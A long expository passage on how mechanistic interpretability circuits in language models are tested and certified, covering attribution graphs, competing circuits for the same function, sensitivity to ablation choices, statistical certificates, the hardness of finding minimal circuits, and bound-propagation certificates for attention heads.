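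Two scores measure how much a graph relies on error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to each important node comes from sources other than error terms. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which improves how the transcoder shares its active features among layers, reports averages of 0.617 and 0.902 over 100 prompts. The two results aren't directly comparable because the models and prompts differ. Even in the newer result, error terms account for more than a third of the influence on the output.

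Anthropic's researchers said that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published case studies are a selection of successes. Some of the failed graphs consist mostly of error terms. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

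Other failures come from freezing attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that this prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended there. It leaves out the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which the theory of induction heads explains. On this type of prompt, the newer method reveals less than the 2021 analysis of two-layer models. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation makes the graphs essentially useless in many cases.

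The OpenMOSS research team has tried to fill the gap by adding interpretable attention units to the graphs. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, offers these extended graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B. Work on open models has grown since Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the basic method available. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a four-billion-parameter Gemma model that also takes images. Human experts still derive the final circuit from each graph.

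Transcoders may not be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replicates one of Anthropic's case studies using the model's own MLP neurons and gets similar results. In the paper's test of subject-verb agreement, a circuit of about 100 neurons is enough to control the behaviour. Neurons have an advantage for verification because they are part of the original model, so a proof doesn't have to account for a transcoder's imitation of it.

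### From one prompt to a class of prompts

The IOI study makes a claim about sentences from 15 templates. An attribution graph covers a single input. Let $f$ be the original model and $\hat{f}_p$ the local replacement model built for prompt $p$. The construction guarantees that

$$\hat{f}_p(p) = f(p)$$

but it implies nothing about $\hat{f}_p(x)$ for a different prompt $x$, since the error terms and attention patterns still belong to $p$. A program could recompute every weight in the graph and confirm it, up to rounding. That would verify a statement about one prompt, and the human labels on the features wouldn't be part of it.

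Collecting more graphs helps only if the same features recur across them. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. People can group the different "during" features under a common label, but a claim about the whole class of prompts then depends on a grouping rule that nobody has stated precisely. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* tries to automate the grouping by measuring how features respond to varied prompts. When its author swapped the places named in prompts about capitals, the results suggested that early and late layers differ in what carries over to the new prompt.

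Another option is to study the transcoder's weights, which don't depend on the prompt. But millions of features share the residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. This problem is more manageable in a restricted domain. Adding two numbers from 0 to 99 requires only 10,000 prompts, so Ameisen and colleagues could record exactly when each feature is active on all of them. From these records, they found some of their earlier mistakes. For example, after looking at ordinary text, they had thought one feature was for any sum ending in 5, but it was for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

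## Why intervention tests can pass for a wrong or incomplete circuit

Anthropic's researchers ran every input for addition, but few circuit studies can do this. Most test a sample of prompts. A quite different circuit might pass the same test, or the model might have a backup mechanism that the circuit leaves out.

### Two circuits for one function

A very small network shows the problem. It takes two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and has to say whether they differ, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) function. It has four hidden neurons:

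$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$$

The output is $y = h_1 - 2h_2 + h_3 + h_4$, and the network answers "different" when $y$ is above 0.75.

| $a, b$ | $h_1 - 2h_2$ | $h_3 + h_4$ | Full output $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | same |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | different |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | different |
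| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | same |

The pair $h_1, h_2$ counts the inputs that are on and cancels the count if both are. The pair $h_3, h_4$ detects each of the two ways the inputs can differ. If we set either pair to zero, the other still gives the right answer for all four input combinations. Two researchers could therefore each report a perfectly faithful circuit but describe different algorithms. Preferring the smaller circuit wouldn't decide between them, because both have two neurons.

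The pairs can give different results on inputs outside the domain. At $a = b = 0.5$, the first pair gives 1 and the second gives 0. This difference is useful only if we care about the behavior at 0.5.

Trained networks have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. They enumerated its circuits, ran each one in isolation, and found 85 with perfect accuracy. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates whose values stay consistent with the activations from layer to layer. The average circuit had 535.8 such readings, so this one network had about 45,500 explanations.

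They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that might hold its intermediate values. They tested each candidate with interchange interventions, copying in the neurons' activations from a run on another input and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms, yet 159 ways of matching intermediate values to neurons passed every test, including at least one for each algorithm.

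As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. The many tasks a language model learns may also reduce the number of competing explanations, but nobody has shown this. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

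They also consider the reply that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation predicts and controls the behaviour. For verification, this is partly right. In the four-neuron example, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are enough when the other two neurons are zero, and so are $h_3$ and $h_4$. A program could prove both statements, but neither theorem would support the claim that the network works by counting *rather than* by comparing.

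Circuits can also differ between models that behave alike. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to say whether a binary sequence contains an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then measured how many hidden units they had to copy from a run on one sequence into a run on another for the network to give the first sequence's answer more than 90% of the time. The number was two in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

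They did the same for attention heads on the task of identifying an indirect object, using GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in random seed. All six were at least 98.9% accurate. GPT-2 small needed three heads, and each of the other five needed two. So we can't assume that a proof about one model's circuit holds for a retrained copy, even if both pass the same behavioural tests.

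Three heads is far fewer than the 26 that Wang and colleagues found for this task in GPT-2 small, but the two counts measure different things. He and colleagues copied the heads' outputs at the last token, and these outputs already depend on earlier heads. Their result is about where the answer passes at the end of the computation, so the other heads may still be necessary.

### The same circuit under different ablations

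The toy circuits get all four answers right when the ablation replaces the other pair's activations with zeros or with their averages. If the ablation instead uses the other pair's activations from an input with the opposite answer, one pair contributes 1 and the other 0 on every input. The total is then always 1, so the network always outputs "different" and the circuit's accuracy falls to 50%.

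Miller and colleagues looked for this kind of sensitivity in published circuits. They list six choices that a researcher has to make:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths
- which replacement values to use
- which token positions to ablate
- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

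They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

The indirect object circuit's original score of 87% came from mean-ablating heads at specified token positions. Ablating connections instead gave substantially higher scores. Ablating connections while keeping the specified positions gave a median score well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. The researchers found this worrying because that version is closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed. Ablating at every position lowered the scores, and resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name.

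The score also depended on smaller choices. It rose as the researchers averaged over more prompts to get the replacement values, and it was higher when sentences named the giver first than when they named the recipient first. It also depended on whether the researchers averaged before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 3 and 3. The ratio of the averages is $3/3$, or 100%, while the average of the ratios is $(300\% + 60\%)/2 = 180\%$. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages, which gave the lower figures on their task.

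Scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts on which the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's logit difference, presumably because the model's own difference was close to zero. Even among the middle half of prompts, scores ranged over as much as 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

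Different ablations can disagree about what belongs to a circuit even when the circuit is already known, so testing them on such a model may not show which one is right. Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, makes models with known circuits. One of them reports, at each position, what fraction of the characters so far are the letter "x". Its only second-layer head reads the position of each token directly from the input. That connection appears to be part of the circuit under zero ablation, which erases the position. It appears not to be under resampling, which replaces the position with the same position from another prompt and so changes nothing.

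This explains why ACDC scored poorly on Tracr models when it used corrupted activations. The reference circuits listed the connections needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues scored ACDC and two other algorithms against the connections needed under resampling, all three recovered the circuits perfectly. So even when the program is fully known, which connections belong to the circuit depends on how removal is defined.

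Tracr shows whether a discovery method can find a circuit under a stated ablation, but only for compiled weights, which are much tidier than trained ones. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers, each trained to follow a chosen circuit. These models are closer to ordinary ones but still artificial, built so that the kind of explanation under test exists. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, uses shared tasks to make scores from different methods comparable, and it includes ordinary pretrained models. But nobody knows the true circuits of those pretrained models, so the benchmark has to rely on faithfulness over sampled prompts, under an ablation that its designers chose.

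### Backups and one-at-a-time ablation

Suppose a researcher tests the four-neuron network by zeroing one neuron at a time. Zeroing $h_1$, $h_3$ or $h_4$ changes none of the four answers. Zeroing $h_2$ changes the answer for $a = b = 1$ from "same" to "different". The researcher could easily but wrongly conclude that only $h_2$ matters. In fact, $h_2$ alone makes the network answer "same" every time, while $h_3$ and $h_4$ compute the whole function without it.

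The backup name movers in the indirect object circuit change their output when other heads are ablated. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference, and a later head adds an extra 2.8 when the first is ablated. Ablating the first head then lowers the logit difference by only 0.2. A researcher can measure the first head's full effect of 3 by holding the later head at its usual value, but that experiment won't reveal the backup.

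Both numbers are correct. The 0.2 is the effect of removing the head when other heads can compensate, and the 3 is what the head contributes when nothing has been removed. Anyone making a circuit claim needs to specify which effect they mean. Finding the backup requires removing heads in combination, and 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, not counting larger groups.

A check that needs less compute is to remove the whole proposed circuit and see whether the rest of the model can still do some of the task. Shi and colleagues ran this as one of three strict tests on the docstring circuit and five other circuits.

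### What statistical tests add

Shi and colleagues call this knockout check the independence test. Their equivalence test, as with the docstring circuit, checks whether the circuit and the model outscore each other equally often, to within 10 percentage points. Their minimality test looks for unnecessary connections by comparing the effect of removing each connection with the effect of removing one from a random path that they added to the circuit.

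| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled with Tracr | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass (an appendix disagrees) |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled circuits passed every test, which suggests the tests aren't impossibly strict. But none of the circuits found in trained models passed the equivalence test. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the Greater-Than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

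Still, the indirect object and Greater-Than circuits were both significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. I read the table as evidence that the circuits include important parts of the model but also leave out some parts that matter or include some that don't. This is a problem mainly for someone who wants an exact statement.

A bad circuit can pass the equivalence and independence tests if there are too few data, because both tests assume that the circuit is good and fail it only if the data contradict this. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often bad circuits pass for this reason. A circuit can also pass the equivalence test despite large errors, as long as they fall about equally often in each direction.

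He and colleagues reverse the burden of proof. They assert a claim only when the evidence against every alternative is strong enough, and they limit the chance of asserting a false one to a chosen level $\alpha$, usually 5%. They call the result a certificate, but it can be wrong, unlike the sound certificates defined at the start.

They also work out how many interventions such a claim must cost. Suppose copying a certain set of heads carries the answer across with probability $\mu$, and the claim is that this probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The hardest alternative to rule out is a model in which the probability is exactly $\tau$. On average, the number of interventions must be at least

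$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}, \qquad D = \mu \ln\frac{\mu}{\tau} + (1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\tau = 0.9$, a test needs at least about 180 interventions if $\mu$ is 0.95, and about 5,200 if it is 0.91. The number grows roughly as the inverse square of the gap between $\mu$ and $\tau$. A typical experiment with 100 prompts is too small when the gap is narrow, and the usual practice of judging the claim by the sample average doesn't reveal this. In the GPT-2 models, that practice accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts, and still 16% of the time with 2,000. The new procedure accepted none of them in 3,600 trials.

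The method also works on larger models. He and colleagues registered 223 claims about seven instruction-tuned models of up to 7.6 billion parameters. Each claim gave an upper limit on the number of heads needed. They certified 220 of the claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. In six cases they also showed that no smaller set was enough, which established the exact number. Three models from the same family recalled capital cities with at least 99.9% accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed exactly two heads, while the smaller and larger ones needed exactly three.

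This fixes the sampling error but not the other problems. The guarantee covers only prompt pairs drawn the same way as the test pairs, under one kind of intervention, and the set of heads can still fail on up to a tenth of those pairs.

### Why finding the smallest circuit is hard

One working pair is enough to show that two heads suffice, but He and colleagues needed 100,000 to 300,000 interventions per model to rule out every pair and show that none does. Exhaustive search is infeasible for larger circuits, since GPT-2 small has more than $10^{28}$ sets of 26 heads.

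A cleverer search can't always avoid this. Take a network with a list of $n$ possible inputs, where input $i$ sets $x_i = 1$ and every other entry to 0. Each hidden neuron responds to a certain set $S$ of the inputs:

$$h_S(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} x_i\Big), \qquad y = \sum_S h_S(x)$$

The network answers "yes" when $y > 0$, and every input activates at least one neuron, so it answers "yes" to all of them. A circuit that keeps some neurons and zeroes the rest agrees with the model on every input if and only if each input still activates a remaining neuron. Finding the smallest faithful circuit therefore means finding the smallest collection of sets that covers the whole list, which is the NP-hard set cover problem. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case, or even guarantee a solution within a factor appreciably better than $\ln n$ of the smallest size.

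Removing components one at a time can leave a circuit much larger than necessary. Suppose one neuron responds to all of 100 inputs and 100 others each respond to a different one. If the search removes the general neuron first, it can't remove any of the others, and it stops with a circuit of 100 neurons when one would have been enough.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham prove that many kinds of circuit query are computationally hard for multilayer perceptrons. Many of these queries stay intractable even when certain features of the network or the circuit are small, and many are also hard to approximate. Some more modest queries have efficient algorithms. For example, an algorithm can find a circuit with at least one indispensable component by removing components until the behaviour breaks, then putting the last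 one back.

These results mean we shouldn't expect a fast method to find the smallest circuit in every network. If ACDC or a gradient method returns a circuit with 68 connections, 68 is only an upper bound on the size of the smallest circuit that passes the same test.

The worst-case proofs use networks built to be difficult, so they don't show that trained language models are hard cases. Training may produce easier ones. The results also don't rule out finding a useful circuit that isn't the smallest, or finding the smallest when it has only two or three heads. A verifier can avoid most of the difficulty by not requiring the smallest circuit. Checking a given circuit on a finite list of prompts is easy, since it takes about two runs per prompt.

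### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

The circuits discussed so far are sets of components. In causal abstraction, researchers make a stronger claim, that the network carries out a particular algorithm. They use an alignment map to translate the network's activations into new coordinates and assign some of these to each variable in the algorithm. They again test the claim with interchange interventions, replacing a variable's coordinates with their values from a run on another input, translating back to activations, and letting the network finish. The score is the share of cases in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's answer after the same swap.

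Most researchers use linear maps, usually rotations, which they find by a training procedure called distributed alignment search. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some such restriction, the test is empty. Any network that solves a task is then a perfect match for any algorithm that solves it, given four further assumptions:

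- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always give different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each variable.

No two inputs share an activation, so a powerful enough map can identify the input from its activation and compute the algorithm's variables from that. After the swap, it can return an activation that makes the remaining layers give the required answer. The map is then computing the algorithm itself, so the test can pass almost regardless of what the network computes.

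The theorem only guarantees that such a map exists, and the map might be impossible to learn from a reasonable amount of data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps between Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a simple algorithm for the indirect object task, whose single variable records the order of the names. With non-linear maps, the score on held-out examples was at or near 100% for randomly initialized models of every size. These models had learned nothing, so they can't have been using the algorithm. The 410-million-parameter model only began to learn the task around training step 3,000, yet the most powerful map scored almost perfectly throughout training.

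In another experiment, small networks received two pairs of vectors and had to decide whether both pairs, or neither, contained equal vectors. Linear maps fitted worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which looks like evidence about where the networks store the relevant variables. This pattern disappeared with non-linear maps. Trained maps don't fit everything in practice, though. One proposed algorithm stayed at about 50% with every map tried, and the researchers suspect that even their non-linear map was too weak for it.

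The natural fix is to allow only linear maps. On the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the linear score rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only at the end of training, as it should. But this fix assumes that models store their variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known causal variable in a pretrained large language model that is stored non-linearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have clearly non-linear representations. Sutter and colleagues read the wider evidence as showing that some concepts are non-linear. If they are right, a linear test could miss a real mechanism, while a more flexible test could pass for a mechanism that isn't there.

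Another response is to set stricter requirements for the explanation. Researchers studying a transformer trained on 2-SAT, a logic puzzle in which every condition involves two variables, first wrote axioms requiring a valid interpretation to match the network at each step as well as in its final answers. They concluded that the model first parses the formula and then tries different assignments of true and false. Such requirements rule out an explanation that gets the right answers by the wrong steps, provided the translation between activations and symbols stays simple. The evidence that the axioms hold is experimental, and the model is small and was trained only on 2-SAT.

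Specifying the algorithm before looking at the network also helps, and formal language theory can sometimes supply one. For adding 1 to a binary number, a logical specification gives three stages that fit into a two-layer transformer. Researchers turned the specification into a causal graph and used distributed alignment search to look for each stage in a trained network. Because the stages are set in advance, researchers can't adjust them to suit the results, and a missing stage counts against the hypothesis. They must still assume how the network encodes each stage, and a high score is still an average over interventions on a model trained for one small task.

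## Certificates that hold over a range of inputs

All the tests so far examine a model one prompt or intervention at a time. Bound propagation, of which interval arithmetic is the simplest kind, covers a whole region of inputs in one calculation. For a language model, the region usually consists of the embedding vectors of one prompt, where each number can change by at most a radius $\epsilon$. The method propagates an enclosure of this region, such as a box, through the network layer by layer and checks the worst case at the end.

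The calculation doesn't have to reach the model's output. To certify where an attention head attends, it only has to reach that head.

### Why attention is hard to bound

An attention score is the product of a query and a key, and both can change with the input. Suppose the query is a single number $q$ between 1 and 3, and two keys are fixed at 2 and 1. The first token's score is $2q$, which ranges from 2 to 6, and the second's is $q$, which ranges from 1 to 3. The first score is always higher, since the difference is $2q - q = q$, which is at least 1. Interval arithmetic can't prove this because the two ranges overlap and it ignores that both scores use the same query.

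Other methods track some of these shared quantities. CROWN, a widely used one, bounds each operation by linear functions but still handles the products inside a score separately. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that these products are the source of the difficulty. Finding the exact worst case for one head is NP-hard when the query varies and the tokens range over boxes, even with only two tokens. If the query is fixed, an algorithm can find the exact worst case in polynomial time, even with softmax included.

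The softmax causes a smaller problem. If each score $s_j$ lies between $\underline{s}_j$ and $\overline{s}_j$, a token's weight is lowest when its own score is lowest and all the others are highest:

$$\underline{A}_j = \frac{e^{\underline{s}_j}}{e^{\underline{s}_j} + \sum_{k \ne j} e^{\overline{s}_k}}$$

The highest weight is calculated the same way. But calculating a range for each weight separately doesn't account for the weights adding up to 1.

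Suppose three weights sum to 1 and lie in $[0.45, 0.7]$, $[0.2, 0.5]$ and $[0.2, 0.4]$. The ranges alone don't prove that the first weight is largest, since they allow the first to be 0.45 and the second 0.5. But because the weights sum to 1, when the first is 0.45 and the third is at least 0.2, the second is at most 0.35. The same limit applies to the third, since the second is also at least 0.2. A higher first weight leaves less for the other two, so the first is always largest by at least 0.1.

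### Three certified properties of attention

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this constraint to certify properties of where a head attends from a given position. There are three:

- **Top-$k$ stability:** the same $k$ tokens get the most attention throughout the region.
- **Evidence mass:** a chosen set of tokens always gets at least a stated share of the attention.
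- **Attention entropy:** the entropy of the weights, which measures how spread out they are, stays within a stated range.

They describe each region with constrained polynomial zonotopes, which are sets defined by polynomials in shared variables. The shared variables represent a query the same way in every score where it appears.

The check for the most-attended token doesn't need the softmax at all, because softmax preserves the order of the scores. Let $\alpha_k$, between $-1$ and 1, say how far the $k$-th embedding coordinate moves as a fraction of $\epsilon$. If the head reads the embeddings directly, a rival token's score minus the top token's score is a quadratic function of these variables, and one can bound it term by term:

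$$c + \sum_k a_k\alpha_k + \sum_k H_{kk}\alpha_k^2 + \sum_{k<l} 2H_{kl}\alpha_k\alpha_l \;\le\; c + \sum_k |a_k| + \sum_k \max(0, H_{kk}) + \sum_{k<l} 2|H_{kl}|$$

For example, if the difference is $-1 + 0.3\alpha_1 + 0.2\alpha_2 + 0.4\alpha_1\alpha_2$, it can't exceed $-0.1$, so the rival token's score stays below the top token's. If the bound is negative for every rival, the top token keeps the highest score throughout the region. GPT-2 applies layer normalization before it computes the scores, so the difference is no longer a polynomial, and Zhang and colleagues add an error term that they bound analytically.

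They tried this on two heads in GPT-2 small's first layer, 0.1 and 0.10. Wang and colleagues had classified both as duplicate-token heads in the indirect object circuit, meaning that they attend from the second occurrence of a name to the first. The new test used 60 prompts with a repeated name to check whether the token each head attended to most from the second occurrence was certifiably stable.

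| Heads | Attend to the duplicate on the original prompt | Certified, $\epsilon = 0.0005$ | $\epsilon = 0.001$ | $\epsilon = 0.002$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 36 of 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 and 0.10 jointly | | 1 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| 0.3 and 0.4 jointly | | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 54 of 60 |

Each certificate guarantees that, on one prompt, no perturbation of the embeddings within the radius changes which token the head attends to most. A head that fails to certify may still be stable, but the bounds are nearly tight in GPT-2's first layer. Across all the heads in that layer, the method certified 70.2% of cases at radius 0.001, and attacks that searched for a perturbation that changes the top token found none in 72.7%. So in most of the cases where head 0.1 fails to certify, some perturbation within the radius probably does change its top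 token.

Head 0.1 attended to the duplicate on only 36 of the original prompts, so ordinary inspection already gave some reason to treat it differently from the other head. Zhang and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they describe the gap between the two heads as invisible to single-input inspection.

In the joint results, a pair of heads certifies when each head certifies separately on the same prompt. This doesn't test whether either head uses the other's output or whether the pair helps with the task. Heads 0.3 and 0.4 pass easily, but the researchers picked them because their attention was stable. Wang and colleagues didn't class them as duplicate-token heads.

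### Deeper layers rely on a sampled error term

To certify a head in a later layer, one must first bound what the earlier layers can send it. Pushing an enclosure through them one by one makes it grow quickly. With this approach, Zhang and colleagues could certify no cases at all in GPT-2's second layer. They therefore approximate all the earlier layers together by a linear function. If $f$ is the function these layers compute, $x_0$ is the original input, $J$ is the matrix of derivatives there and $\delta$ is the perturbation, then

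$$f(x_0 + \delta) = f(x_0) + J\delta + R, \qquad |R_i| \le \epsilon \sup_{z} \big\lVert \nabla f_i(z) - \nabla f_i(x_0) \big\rVert_1$$

where $z$ ranges over the region and the norm adds up absolute values. The inequality is a theorem, but someone has to compute the right-hand side, which is the most that the derivatives can change anywhere in the region. Zhang and colleagues estimate it by taking the largest change at 30 sampled points, adding a correction for variation between the points and multiplying by a safety factor.

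| What they certified | Radius | Certified | Survived attack | Error term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first-layer top token | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | analytical |
| GPT-2 small, second-layer top token | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | sampled |
| GPT-2 small, third-layer top token | 0.001 | 27.1% | 62.5% | sampled |
| GPT-2 medium, second-layer top token | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | sampled |
| GPT-2 small, predicted next token | 0.002 | 40.0% | 90.0% | sampled |

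The deeper results improve greatly on older methods such as CROWN, which certified only 0.2% of the second-layer cases in GPT-2 small. But they don't meet the definition of a sound certificate, because the true maximum may lie between the sampled points. This happened with an earlier version of the next-token check, which used a safety factor of 1.5, and two of its certified predictions changed under attack. The researchers raised the factor to 2.0, which removed both errors and cut the certified share at radius 0.002 from 54% to 40%. They then found no contradictions in 450 checks of final outputs on GPT-2 small and BERT-tiny. Since they had chosen the new factor to fix failures in this same kind of test, the result is only weak evidence that the factor is large enough elsewhere.

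Zhang and colleagues also have a proved bound on $R$, but it is too loose for them to use. In a small four-layer model, the sampled estimate was between 0.05% and 1.33% of the proved bound. They present this as validation of the estimate, but it isn't, because a number far below a proved upper bound may not be an upper bound itself.

A more serious problem affects the first layer, where every step is supposed to be analytical. A successful attack is a counterexample, so a sound method cannot certify a larger share of cases than the share that survives attack. But for evidence mass in GPT-2's first layer, the method certified 95.4% of cases at radius 0.001 while 89.0% survived, and 85.4% at radius 0.005 while only 44.8% survived. If the certification and survival figures describe the same 480 cases and the same property, at least 40% of the cases at the larger radius were both certified and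 successfully attacked.

In the paper's explanation, the attack disrupts evidence mass that the method certifies as preserved, but that would make those certificates false. The entropy results have the same problem, since at radius 0.001 the certified range is 0.044 wide but the range observed under attack is 0.049. The 450 clean checks covered only the models' final outputs, so they don't resolve the conflict. Until someone explains it, the evidence-mass and entropy certificates for GPT-2 shouldn't count as proved. The top-token results in GPT-2's first layer don't show this conflict, and their check doesn't use the softmax bounds that the other two certificates need.

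### Measuring how loose a certificate is

A verifier can return "unknown" because the model is fragile or because the bound is loose. Ataei gives a way to tell which for a single attention head. The method bounds the head's output along a chosen direction, with the head's weights fixed and its input tokens free to vary within stated convex sets. If $p^*$ is the true worst case and $r$ is the certified limit, soundness requires $r \ge p^*$, and the gap $r - p^*$ measures how loose the bound is.

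Ataei's method replaces the products of unknowns with new variables that must satisfy joint constraints, so it tracks where the head attends together with what it reads there. The result is a conic program, a type of convex optimization problem that standard solvers handle well. Ataei proves that the gap shrinks with the square of the radius $\rho$, with limits that one can compute in advance. The output moves roughly in proportion to $\rho$. Halving a small radius therefore cuts the gap to about a quarter but the movement only to about half, so the certificate becomes more accurate relative to what it measures.

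Methods that bound one operation at a time add up the operations' worst cases, even when no single input could produce them all. On GPT-2 small, the conic certificate was tighter than CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty.

If the chosen direction is the difference between two tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix, and the scale of the final layer normalization is held constant, the certificate bounds the head's direct contribution to the difference between those tokens' logits. The induction inequality uses this quantity, and a single bound on it could replace separate bounds on the attention and on what the head writes. The bound excludes other components' contributions and any effect the head has through later layers. The GPT-2 tests also perturbed the normalized vectors that each head reads. For a head in layer 5, the certified region is a set of layer-5 vectors,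 and a separate proof would have to show which prompts produce vectors in that set.

### What these certificates say about induction

A first-layer certificate can cover the previous-token head that induction relies on, by showing that the head keeps attending one position back. It can also cover a head that attends to an earlier copy of the current token. It can't cover the induction head itself, because that head's keys depend on an earlier layer.

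Zhang and colleagues report tests on 30 "induction-pattern" prompts, in which the last token repeats the first, but all the heads they tested are in GPT-2's first layer. According to the text, ten of the twelve heads pass all three queries, while head 0.5 fails on its top token and head 0.10 fails on entropy. The table doesn't fit this well. At radius 0.001, the top token is certified on only 43% of prompts for head 0.6 and 27% for head 0.8, and the evidence mass on only 10% and 13%. The experiment tests how stable attention is on repeated tokens, and none of these heads performs the second step of induction.

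The paper's other induction experiment trains a two-layer model with two heads per layer and eight-dimensional vectors. According to the appendix, the task is to attend to a token that carries a boosted signal and a positional marker. The main text calls this token a duplicate, but a model can find a marked token without matching it to an earlier one or predicting what came after. The experiment tests pruning rather than induction, and the pruning result is interesting.

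Removing either head left accuracy on ordinary inputs at 100%. The loss was about 50,000 times more sensitive to the input when measured at head 1 than at head 0, so a common rule based on gradients would have removed head 0. Head 1 had the more stable attention, with a certified top token in 97% of cases at radius 0.02, compared with 72% for head 0. The researchers took this stability as a sign that head 1 wasn't responding to the input, and removed it. The remaining model kept 100% accuracy under attack, compared with 90% when head 0 was removed instead.

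They repeated this with 20 training seeds. At radius 0.05, the two rules chose different heads in eight of the models, and the certificate rule gave the more robust model every time. Accuracy under attack averaged 84.5% with the certificate rule and 78.5% with the gradient rule. So on this task the less certifiable head was the useful one. A head that always attends to the first token would pass every stability test while ignoring the rest of the prompt, so a certificate of stable attention is not by itself evidence that a head carries out a mechanism.

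Certifying induction would require carrying a bound on the previous-token head through to the second layer's keys. The second-layer method has roughly this form, but its results depend on the sampled error term, and each would cover only a small region around one prompt. Zhang and colleagues leave certificates for circuits of composing heads to future work.

### Certifying a circuit against the whole model

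Hadad and colleagues certify the relation that circuit researchers usually care about, which is whether the circuit's output stays close to the model's. They use their paired encoding of circuit and network for two properties:

- **Input robustness** is the basic faithfulness claim with fixed replacement values, where the domain consists of small regions around chosen examples.
- **Patching robustness** fixes the examples and lets the replacement values vary. A second input $z$ ranges over its own region and runs through the full network, and the encoding copies the resulting activations into the removed parts of the circuit. The circuit has to stay within $\delta$ whatever $z$ is.

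Patching robustness covers every replacement that an input in the stated region can produce, but nothing outside that region.

To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and remove components one at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier proves that the property still holds. They compare this with the same search using sampled inputs, on four image datasets with 100 circuits each. The table shows the results for input robustness, with zeros as the replacement values.

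| Dataset | Sampled circuits that are robust | Average size, sampled and proved | Seconds per circuit, sampled and proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5, 19.2 | 0.23, 2,971 |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6, 15.8 | 0.31, 612 |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9, 29.6 | 0.11, 991 |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8, 6.8 | 0.01, 180 |

The proved circuits are 100% robust because the search never removes a component without a proof. The low rates for the sampled circuits are more informative. These circuits had passed a test on sampled inputs from the same kind of region, yet more than half of them failed somewhere in it. The proved circuits needed only a few extra components, but finding them took far more computation, about 50 minutes per circuit on CIFAR-10 instead of a quarter of a second.

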